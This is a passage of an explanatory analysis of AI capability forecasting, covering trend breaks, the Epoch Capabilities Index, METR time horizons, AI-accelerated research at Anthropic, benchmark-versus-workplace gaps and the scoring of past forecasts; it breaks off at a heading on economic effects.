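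Progress looks smoother in some practical measures. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found mostly incremental improvements that formed a fairly smooth curve over several years. This is compatible with Sherry and Thompson's results because a working program can combine many small improvements, while a theoretical limit on the number of steps changes only when someone finds a fundamentally better method. AI training depends on many algorithms and on data, so its efficiency may behave more like the practical measures. Sherry and Thompson studied only algorithms that give exact answers, so their rates do not apply directly to neural networks.

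### What adding components does to the tail

The way a technology's components combine determines how often a break threatens the whole technology. If each of five components has an independent 2% chance a year of ceasing to improve, at least one breaks in 9.6% of years. The table compares two cases. In one, the components multiply and contribute equally to growth on a logarithmic scale. In the other, every component is a bottleneck, so any break stops the whole technology from improving.

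| Components | Chance of a break in a year | Growth lost per break if components multiply | Chance of losing at least half the growth in a year if components multiply | Chance of losing all growth in a year if each is a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | All | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 9.6% | One fifth | About 1 in 13,000 | 9.6% |
| 20 | 33% | One twentieth | Practically zero | 33% |

A shared cause can be much more likely to stop several components than independent breaks are. If an event that stops every component, such as a collapse in investment, also has a 0.5% chance of happening each year, it is about 64 times as likely as three or more independent breaks among five components.

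When factors multiply, a tenfold leap in one of them raises the result tenfold, however many other factors there are. When costs add, making one of five equal parts ten times cheaper lowers the total by only 18%, while making it ten times more expensive raises the total by 180%. A product with many parts can therefore have a heavier tail of cost increases than of cost reductions.

Adding components also reduces heavy tails less than it reduces ordinary volatility. If the shocks are normal, an extreme total usually requires several components to have large shocks in the same direction, but if they are heavy-tailed, one component is usually responsible. A single component that follows the Student t distribution used above has about a one in 2,400 chance of a ten-standard-deviation surprise. If five such components have shocks that add on a logarithmic scale, the chance of a ten-standard-deviation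 surprise in their total is still about one in 5,000, whereas under a normal distribution it would practically never happen.

Researchers disagree about whether one innovation dominates AI's algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the logarithmic gain to the Transformer, while *Algorithmic progress in language models* attributes about 20% of nine years of gains to it. If the lower figure is right, most of the progress came from other improvements, and averaging across them would make the trend smoother.

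### Surprises in technology over time

Most of the jumps in the AI Impacts survey happened after 1800. This may partly reflect better records, since the team could not identify a clear jump without enough earlier data. Grace sees no obvious increase in the frequency of jumps since 1800. Seven of the nine clear jumps since 1900 happened by 1960.

If jumps had been equally likely throughout 1900 to 2019, the chance of at least seven of the nine falling in the first half would be about 9%, so the data do not establish a decline. An increase fits the data less well than a constant rate does. If jumps had been twice as common after 1960, the chance of two or fewer falling in the second half would be less than 1%.

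That calculation treats the jumps as independent, but three of the nine came between 1956 and 1958 and involved aircraft, missiles or objects sent into space. Also, if technologies now improve faster, a recent advance has to be larger than an earlier one to count as ten years of progress. The survey gives no sign that surprises have become more frequent, but it might have missed an increase where trends are fast.

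Sherry and Thompson found that researchers improved 34% of known families of exact algorithms in the 1970s and a smaller share in each later decade. Some algorithms had already reached their theoretical limit, and researchers may have moved to approximate methods, which the study left out. The data end in 2019.

### Surprises in AI over time

Several measures suggest that AI progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared curves by how well each predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four capability measures had accelerated since 2023, and two separate straight lines predicted those three best. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its capability index to April 2024. It also reports a 40% acceleration in October 2024 in the *time horizon* measured by the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon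 is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

These accelerations roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, so they probably reflect one event rather than separate surprises. Their size is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the index grew about 8 points a year before the break and 15 after it, but warns that values from before 2023 are highly uncertain.

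A single break could be a one-time gain. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) fits separate S-curves to progress in base models and in reasoning. The combined curve levels off in the near future unless there is another breakthrough. Growth had not levelled off by November 2026, when Epoch AI still found a steady rise of 14 points a year. This steady growth is also evidence against a series of further breaks in the index since September 2024.

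There is some evidence of a later acceleration. One piece is the December 2025 break in the compute multiplier. Another is a November 2026 report, described by Globaia, in which METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has about doubled. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

The scale of a measure can also create or hide an acceleration. *General capability* points out that the intervals on Epoch AI's index depend on modelling assumptions, so a ten-point gain may represent different amounts of improvement at different levels. A break is more convincing if it appears both in an index and in a quantity with natural units, such as cost or time.

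Forecasters must also choose a baseline. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends a trend from a fixed period, because a moving baseline might never show a break even if progress accelerates greatly. For example, if the growth rate rises by 20% each year, no single year departs much from the latest trend, but after five years growth is about 2.5 times as fast, which a fixed baseline would show. After one lasting break, however, every later year looks surprising against the fixed baseline. Forecasters who want to know how often breaks occur should therefore count the break once and then update the trend.

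On a generous count, AI has had two breaks since mid-2023, one in 2024 and one in December 2025. Two breaks in three and a half years are consistent with a true average rate anywhere from one every 14 years to two a year. Researchers also looked for these breaks in measures where progress already seemed fast, which makes the true rate even harder to estimate.

To show that breaks are becoming more common, researchers would need to compare two periods. Suppose the annual chance of a break in each trend doubled from 10% in one decade to 20% in the next. Ten independent trends would have about 10 breaks in the first decade and 20 in the second, a difference just large enough to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Most AI records cover six years or less, and investment and shared research connect many of the trends, so the records contain much less evidence than this example assumes.

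## Turning the input trends into a capability forecast

A forecaster who correctly predicts effective compute still does not know what AI models will be able to do with it. According to ryan_greenblatt (2025) in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, there were reasonable arguments that the large increase in training during 2025 would let models complete software tasks that take a person eight hours. Developers did scale up training, but GPT-5, released that August, had a time horizon of a little over two hours.

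The effect of extra computation depends partly on how developers use it. Much of it now goes into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. This method has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction. Forecasters therefore need a measure of capability, a rule that links the measure to the inputs, and some idea of how well the measure represents real work.

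### The Epoch Capabilities Index

To combine many benchmarks into one index, Epoch AI estimates how hard each benchmark is as well as how capable each model is. In the method that Ho and colleagues developed, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues chose the values that best fitted 1,324 scores. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models took both tests.

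On this scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 0.67. At that rate, scores on a benchmark with an α of 4 would rise from 10% to 90% in two years.

Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's rescaled version of the index in November 2026, five points above GPT-6 Astra. Five points is about four months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. The scale's zero point and units are arbitrary, so a score of 174 does not mean a model is 3% more capable than one with 169.

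A single capability score also hides differences in what models do well. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is especially uncertain because few models have scored well on them.

### METR's time horizon

METR's measure has more natural units. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation calculates it:

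1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. For tasks without reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. It runs an AI agent on each task six times.
3. It fits a curve for the probability of success, p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where t is the human time and β sets the steepness. The 50% time horizon is h, because p is 50% when t equals h.

The horizon measures task difficulty rather than how long an AI model works, and models usually finish much faster than people. Success rates also vary widely among tasks of that length, rather than all being near 50%. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

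The tasks were becoming too easy to measure recent models reliably. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's next update, in November, added much longer and more open-ended tasks and showed that some capabilities were still growing exponentially (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

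The growth rate is better established than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

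Multiplying human time by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI models to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with human time. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Ho and colleagues found that the two measures are closely related. Their fitted formula for the horizon in minutes is

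h = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

which accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. It gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours, somewhat above METR's measurement. Growth of 0.55 units a year implies that horizons double about every four months. The exponential also magnifies errors, so an error of 0.1 units in capability changes the horizon by a factor of 1.4.

### The acceleration in 2024

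Both measures began to rise faster in 2024. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives a long-run doubling time of seven months, which may have shortened to four in 2024. Greenblatt's figures suggest a more gradual shortening, from about 210 days historically to 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025.

The usual explanation is the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning. But OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview, in September 2024, five months after the estimated break in Epoch AI's index, so either the date of the break is imprecise or something else contributed.

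Fithian's result suggests that part of the acceleration in time horizons could come from measuring tasks by how long they take humans. By Ho and colleagues' formula, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached 15 minutes by October 2024. Models were therefore crossing the range in which longer tasks are hardly more difficult, so steady improvement would have looked like faster growth. This cannot explain the short doubling time in 2025, when the best models were already past 30 minutes, or the acceleration in the index, which does not use human times.

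### Extrapolating the output measure

The simplest forecast extends the trend in the capability measure without using the inputs. In January 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours. Cotra calculated that the long-run trend would bring it to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, then raised the median forecast to 24 hours in case the faster recent trend continued. The 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached about half the median forecast.

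This method's forecast depends most on which past period is extrapolated. Over two years, a seven-month doubling time gives 11-fold growth and a four-month doubling time gives 64-fold growth. Epoch AI's index, which uses a different scale, has the same problem. Extending its growth since September 2024 gives a score of about 188 in November 2027, while the slower rate for non-reasoning models gives 180.

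Extrapolation also assumes that whatever drove past progress will continue. Ho and colleagues extended their trend three years, to October 2028, and got a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. They caution that this simple forecast does not account for the drivers of the trend, any of which might slow down.

### Fitting S-curves instead

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* argues that the same time-horizon data could describe growth that is about to level off. It treats a model's horizon as the product of two components:

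h = γ₁ × base ability × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning ability)

Each ability follows an S-curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. Growth slows after a curve's midpoint, which is November 2024 in the fitted curve for base ability and June 2026 in the one for reasoning ability. The paper also fits a single S-curve to the horizons, with a midpoint in June 2025.

Both versions fitted the 15 frontier models better than METR's exponential did, measured by squared errors in the horizon itself. This measure gives the most weight to the latest models, because a ten-minute error counts the same for a model with a five-minute horizon as for one with a two-hour horizon. The two-part curve also has more parameters to adjust.

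Later models rule out the single curve. An S-curve levels off at twice its midpoint value, and GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes two months after the midpoint, so the ceiling should be about four and a half hours at most. Opus 4.5 had already reached about five hours when the paper came out, but the paper's data ended just before that model. Even the low end of Opus 4.6's 95% range is above the ceiling.

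The two-part curve allowed for rapid growth until June 2026 and a slowdown afterwards. No slowdown is visible so far. Fable 5.2's score in November was above the earlier trend for reasoning models, and METR still found exponential growth in its update that month.

The paper presents the curve as a hypothesis rather than a firm forecast, and it allows that a new breakthrough could restart growth. That makes the hypothesis hard to test, because almost any continued growth could count as the start of another S-curve. A forecaster could make it testable by listing in advance which developments would count as breakthroughs.

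The paper's mathematics is still useful for a composite technology. If several equal S-curves are multiplied together and pass their midpoints one after another, the growth rate is roughly proportional to the number that have not yet levelled off. Exponential growth can continue only if new components arrive as fast as old ones level off.

### From effective compute to capability

A forecaster who expects the inputs to change can link capability to effective compute, E. The simplest rule is

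C = a + b × log₁₀ E

where b is the gain in capability from each tenfold increase in effective compute. If training computation grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold, or by 1.18 on this logarithmic scale. Capability has grown by 0.55 units a year, so b is about 0.47.

If growth in training computation slows to 2.5-fold a year, effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year and capability grows by 0.41 units a year instead of 0.55. The time horizon's doubling time then lengthens from about four months to five and a half, a change that direct extrapolation would miss.

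The large uncertainty about algorithmic efficiency affects the forecast less than its size suggests. If efficiency has grown sixfold a year rather than twofold, effective compute has grown faster, but each tenfold increase in it has produced less capability. The two changes cancel as long as all the inputs keep growing at their past rates. Even if growth in training computation halves, raising the estimate of algorithmic progress from twofold to sixfold a year raises the forecast only from 0.38 to 0.44 units a year. A forecaster who changes the estimate for future algorithms without recalculating b would greatly exaggerate the uncertainty.

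The method depends most on b staying constant. It also assumes that algorithmic efficiency keeps rising at the same rate when growth in computation slows, an assumption that would not hold for scale-dependent algorithms.

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, estimated when AI models would match top researchers in "research taste", or skill at choosing what to investigate. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) extends the recent pace of AI progress and gives a date of July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in the parameters. It assumes that AI's own contribution to research does not speed up progress any further.

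### How much faster Anthropic is progressing

That recent pace comes from METR's study of Anthropic, which tested whether AI is already speeding up its own development. METR staff worked at the company for 11 weeks between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

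METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Analysis | Growth since October 2025, relative to before |
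|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration but is very uncertain. Other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR is confident faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration.

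Part of the gain could be a one-time jump. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. Data from unreleased models makes that less plausible. The pseudonymous commenter dprkay (2026) replotted the data in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits well. In that case progress would still have accelerated, but a forecaster who extrapolated the full 1.9 times would be counting the one-time jump again every year.

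### Simulating research with feedback

If AI speeds up research, neither method above is enough, because each year's progress changes the rate of the next. Forecasters can simulate the loop:

1. The capability of current models determines how much research labour AI adds.
2. This labour combines with computation for experiments to produce research effort.
3. Research effort improves algorithms, but each improvement is harder to find than the last.
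4. Better algorithms and more training computation raise effective compute, which determines the capability of the next models.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards through this loop from METR's estimate. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. If algorithms supply half of the growth in effective compute, and training computation grows no faster than before, algorithmic progress has to triple for overall progress to double. If algorithms supply two thirds, their progress has to rise 2.5-fold. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the acceleration and its causes.

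Cotra then assumes that labour and computation for experiments matter equally, so research effort is proportional to the square root of each. Labour must therefore rise by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or four- to ninefold. Because ideas also get harder to find, Cotra puts the necessary increase today at perhaps tenfold. Anthropic staff informally report about 12-fold. Both figures are rough, so their agreement is only weak support for the estimate.

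The assumption about how easily labour can replace computation matters a great deal. In the earlier example with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, unlimited labour could at most double research effort, so AI labour alone could not have tripled the pace of algorithmic progress. If METR is right about both the acceleration and its cause, either computation for experiments is a weaker bottleneck than in that example, or AI is also helping researchers choose better experiments.

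Lifland and colleagues estimate that METR's findings imply a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. This is consistent with attributing 80% of the extra growth to AI, since 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their simulation gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November 2026.

They responded by keeping only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate. They also made several simpler forecasts of when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would arrive. They define this roughly as AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

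| Method | Forecast arrival |
|---|---|
| Simulation, matched to a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the research speedup gained per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI increases their output | Mid-2028 |

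Before the update, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, gave a 50% chance of such a system before 2029. Afterwards, all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually every task would arrive before 2028.

Most of the methods rely on METR's estimate or on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The simulation is also sensitive to recent history. When Lifland and colleagues added a requirement that the speedup be 1.2-fold in May 2026, the forecast moved later, because the speedup was growing more slowly than in most of the simulated futures.

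Matching the simulation to exactly 1.7 also ignores the uncertainty in that number. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra growth, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times implies a speedup from AI of 1.2 to 2.6 times. The lower value would have been far less surprising under the original model. A forecaster should give weight to the whole range, and to the possibility that the original model was closer to the truth than METR's estimate.

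### Benchmark tasks and real work

Even a correct forecast of benchmark performance may overstate what models can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark results with data that OpenAI and Google released on how well AI does research tasks inside their companies. The comparison uses the 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. For the same models, horizons calculated from Epoch AI's index were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

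The gap is even larger if the benchmark horizon is for the best model available. Naam estimates that horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for the workplace horizon (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

Other evidence suggests that benchmarks overstate the models' abilities. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR found that agents did worse on messier work. According to its November update, METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, including the two models with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index.

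Critics have offered several replies to Naam:

- **The index may be the wrong starting point.** METR did not measure these benchmark horizons directly. They come from converting index scores, and the conversion magnifies small errors. To explain a 33-fold gap, however, the capability score would have to be wrong by about 0.95 units, or 1.7 years of progress.
- **Anthropic may be far ahead.** The comparison uses little data from Anthropic, which has released less. But its lead on the public index in November was only about four months, which would account for roughly a twofold difference in horizons.
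- **Some workplace tasks may be impossible.** A model cannot finish a task if it lacks access to a necessary file, for example. This matters much more at an 80% success rate than at 50%.

In principle, the last reply could explain most of the gap. Suppose a model's 80% horizon is normally a fifth of its 50% horizon. If 10% of workplace tasks are impossible, the 80% horizon falls by a factor of 2.2. If 19% are impossible, the 80% horizon falls by a factor of 32, while the 50% horizon falls by less than half. Comparing the 50% horizons would therefore show whether impossible tasks are the main cause.

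The units differ too. METR's human times come from people who are new to the project, whom METR compares to new hires or freelancers. An employee who knows the code might need 15 minutes for a task that takes an outsider an hour, so the same model would have a shorter horizon when measured against employees.

The growth of the gap matters more for a forecast than its size. If the ratio stayed at 33, workplace horizons would remain five doublings behind, or about 20 months at a four-month doubling time. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than benchmark trends implied. Four months of data from one company is weak evidence of a trend. Staff may also have assigned harder tasks as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress.

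### From input growth to a capability range

Suppose a forecaster wants to predict the 50% time horizon in February 2028, starting from Opus 4.6 two years earlier. Training computation grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows 225-fold over the two years. With b at 0.47, capability rises by 1.1 units. By Ho and colleagues' formula, this lengthens the horizon 58-fold, from 12 hours to about 700, or four months of full-time work.

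The table changes one assumption at a time. The workplace row applies Naam's ratio for OpenAI to the 50% horizon, although Naam measured it at the 80% horizon.

| Assumption | Range | Horizon in February 2028 | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past algorithmic efficiency, with b recalculated | 2× to 6× a year | 700 hours | 1 |
| Future growth in training computation | 2.5× to 6× a year | 250 to 910 hours | 3.7 |
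| Past growth in capability | 0.45 to 0.67 units a year | 330 to 1,700 hours | 5 |
| Opus 4.6's horizon | 5.3 to 66 hours | 310 to 3,800 hours | 12 |
| Workplace horizon compared with benchmark horizon | 33 times shorter to equal | 21 to 700 hours | 33 |
| Pace of progress with AI's help | 1 to 2 times the past rate | 700 to 40,000 hours | 58 |

Feedback from AI research adds the most uncertainty to the forecast, followed by inferring performance on real work from benchmark results. Growth in training computation adds much less, because forecasters can measure it comparatively well.

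If the errors are independent, the first four assumptions give a range of about 150 to 4,800 hours for the benchmark horizon. Allowing for feedback raises the top to about 62,000 hours, or about 30 years of full-time work. Allowing for the workplace gap lowers the bottom to about 15 hours, or two working days. Some of the ranges behind these limits are statistical and others are judgements, so the limits do not form a 95% band. Regular measurements of workplace performance, and of how much AI speeds up research at several companies, would narrow them far more than better data on chips or data centres, which would barely help.

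## Scoring AI forecasts against what happened

Since 2022, forecasters have published many predictions about AI with specific dates, and enough of those dates have passed for the predictions to be scored. Most of the capability forecasts were too low. Forecasts of economic effects have a more mixed record, and few people have scored forecasts of chips, computation or electric power.

### Error, coverage and bias

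The logarithmic forecast error suits quantities with no upper limit, such as revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores forecasts from 421 people surveyed by the website AI Digest. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion. The actual figure was $30.4 billion, which gives an error of +0.64, where a positive error means the forecast was too low.

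Benchmark scores cannot exceed 100%, so ratios between them can mislead. A rise from 98% to 99% barely changes the score but halves the number of mistakes. The *log odds* of a score p, ln(p/(1 − p)), avoid this problem. Rises from 2% to 4%, from 10% to 20% and from 98% to 99% each add about 0.7 to 0.8 to the log odds. If a model's underlying capability improves steadily, the log odds of its score rise in a straight line.

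*Coverage* is the share of outcomes that fall inside a forecaster's stated ranges. Some survey respondents gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. An average of 81% of these ranges contained the result for the five benchmarks in the survey, but only 58% did for revenue. Everyone who answered a question was forecasting the same outcome, so these figures are based on only six outcomes.

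*Bias* is the average error with its sign kept, and a forecaster with good coverage can still be biased. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scores forecasts by several groups and by Todd. Three of Todd's five formal forecasts were within range, and the other two were much too low. If the ranges ran from the 25th to the 75th percentile, about half the outcomes should have fallen outside them, so the coverage was good. The two low forecasts are only weak evidence of bias, because two misses would be in the same direction half the time by chance.

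For yes-or-no questions, the *Brier score* squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its models' official risk ratings in several areas. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, so the average Brier score was 0.26. Answering 50% every time would have scored slightly better, at 0.25.

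### Misses with a shared cause

A single mistake can cause many forecasts to miss. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores a 2022 tournament that included three AI benchmarks, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave the results that occurred probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%, respectively, while experts gave them 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%.

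If the three results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about one in 740 that all three would occur. But general improvement in language models raises scores on all three benchmarks. If the results always occurred together, the chance could be as high as one in 14 (7.2%). The superforecasters were still too pessimistic, but these results are much weaker evidence against them than three independent misses would be.

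More generally, n errors with correlation ρ between each pair tell us as much about a forecaster's bias as this number of independent errors:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If misses have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, ten of them count as 1.2 independent misses, and adding more can't raise the total above 1.25. Recent misses on mathematics, coding and time horizons probably share causes, so we should not count each benchmark as a separate surprise.

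### Forecasts of capability

The AI Digest respondents forecast benchmark scores well. Their median forecast for the end-of-2025 score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They were also almost exactly right on RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research. They underestimated progress on Cybench, a cybersecurity test (62% forecast, 82% actual), and on OSWorld, which tests computer use (60% forecast, 72.6% actual). They overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test (88% forecast, 80.9% actual). Half the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so this group was unusually inclined to expect rapid progress.

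The 339 experts surveyed in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a project run by the Forecasting Research Institute and known as LEAP, made more cautious forecasts. The median expert expected a FrontierMath score of 75% by 2030, and only 23% of the experts expected 90% or more. According to Todd, AI had reached 94% by September 2026.

Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, forecast 32% for the end of 2026. That was higher than most panellists' forecasts but lower than the 40% that the AI Digest respondents had correctly expected a year sooner. Todd's error against the September score was +3.5 in log odds.

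The panel's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, was outdated within weeks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert forecast for the test's hard problems was a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed on 20 December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 higher, at 53%.

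A reader noted in a comment on the institute's post that the test set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. That score is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 12% to 62%. The question was also about the best score by any model, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be inflated by luck. The panel clearly lost on the question as written, but the true improvement in programming could be smaller than the scores imply.

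In spring 2026, LEAP asked respondents to forecast the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Before the survey closed, METR measured a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Todd had forecast 6 hours and considers his forecast on track.

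The largest misses were in mathematics. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes AI Impacts' December 2024 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. According to Todd, their median estimate was that AI would first solve an unsolved problem of the kind on the Millennium Prize list (seven famous problems chosen in 2000) in about 2054. Todd adds that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026, and that it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

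The 277 experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were less pessimistic about the same list. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the problems by 2040. If the chance was the same every year, it was about 6% in the first year, when the apparent solution came. Todd gave 7% by December 2027.

### The pace of AI 2027

Some forecasts overestimated the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how AI might automate its own development by 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that the scenario's quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. This is the average across categories of prediction; the average across individual predictions is 75%.

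The forecasts' accuracy varied between measures. The score on SWE-bench Verified was forecast to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but rose less than a fifth of that amount, to 74.5%. METR's 80% time horizon kept pace with a central path from the forecasting model behind the scenario, but advanced at only 66% of the pace of the originally published curve, which contained an error. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion.

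Later data showed progress closer to the scenario's pace. By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put progress at 70% to 90% of that pace. Progress slower than the scenario's should not have surprised its authors, because their median dates for artificial general intelligence were later than 2027, the year they considered most likely.

Predictions from public figures were often even more optimistic. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 predictions, of which five had been settled by August. The only one that came true was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses included predictions that AI would write 90% of code and that agents would join the workforce in 2025. The ledger deliberately chooses the most prominent predictions, so it does not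 represent forecasters in general. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders expect in six months takes six to 18 months.

### Forecasts of inputs

Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, and the problem is particularly serious for forecasts of AI's inputs. Lifland and Kokotajlo judge that computation grew mostly as *AI 2027* predicted, except perhaps for the size of the largest training run. Their best guess in February 2026 was that no leading company had trained a model with substantially more computation than GPT-4.5, released a year earlier, but they were very uncertain because companies keep these figures secret.

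Forecasts of electric power cannot be scored yet. LEAP's median expert expects the world's hyperscale data centres, those that draw at least 100 megawatts, to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 in 2030, or about 17% a year. The total includes data centres that do little AI work, so we would learn little about the supply of AI computing even if the forecast proved correct.

Without a record of scored forecasts, hindcasts are the best check. Extrapolating 2023's growth in AI chip sales would have overestimated mid-2026 sales about ninefold, an error of −2.2. Extrapolating trends in inputs can therefore be as inaccurate as extrapolating trends in capability, though in this case the error was in the opposite direction.

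If Lifland and Kokotajlo are right about training runs, a forecaster who combined input trends could have overestimated the size of the largest training run and underestimated the capability gained from each unit of computation. Because these errors would have partly cancelled, checking only the final capability forecast would have hidden both.

### Forecasts of economic effects

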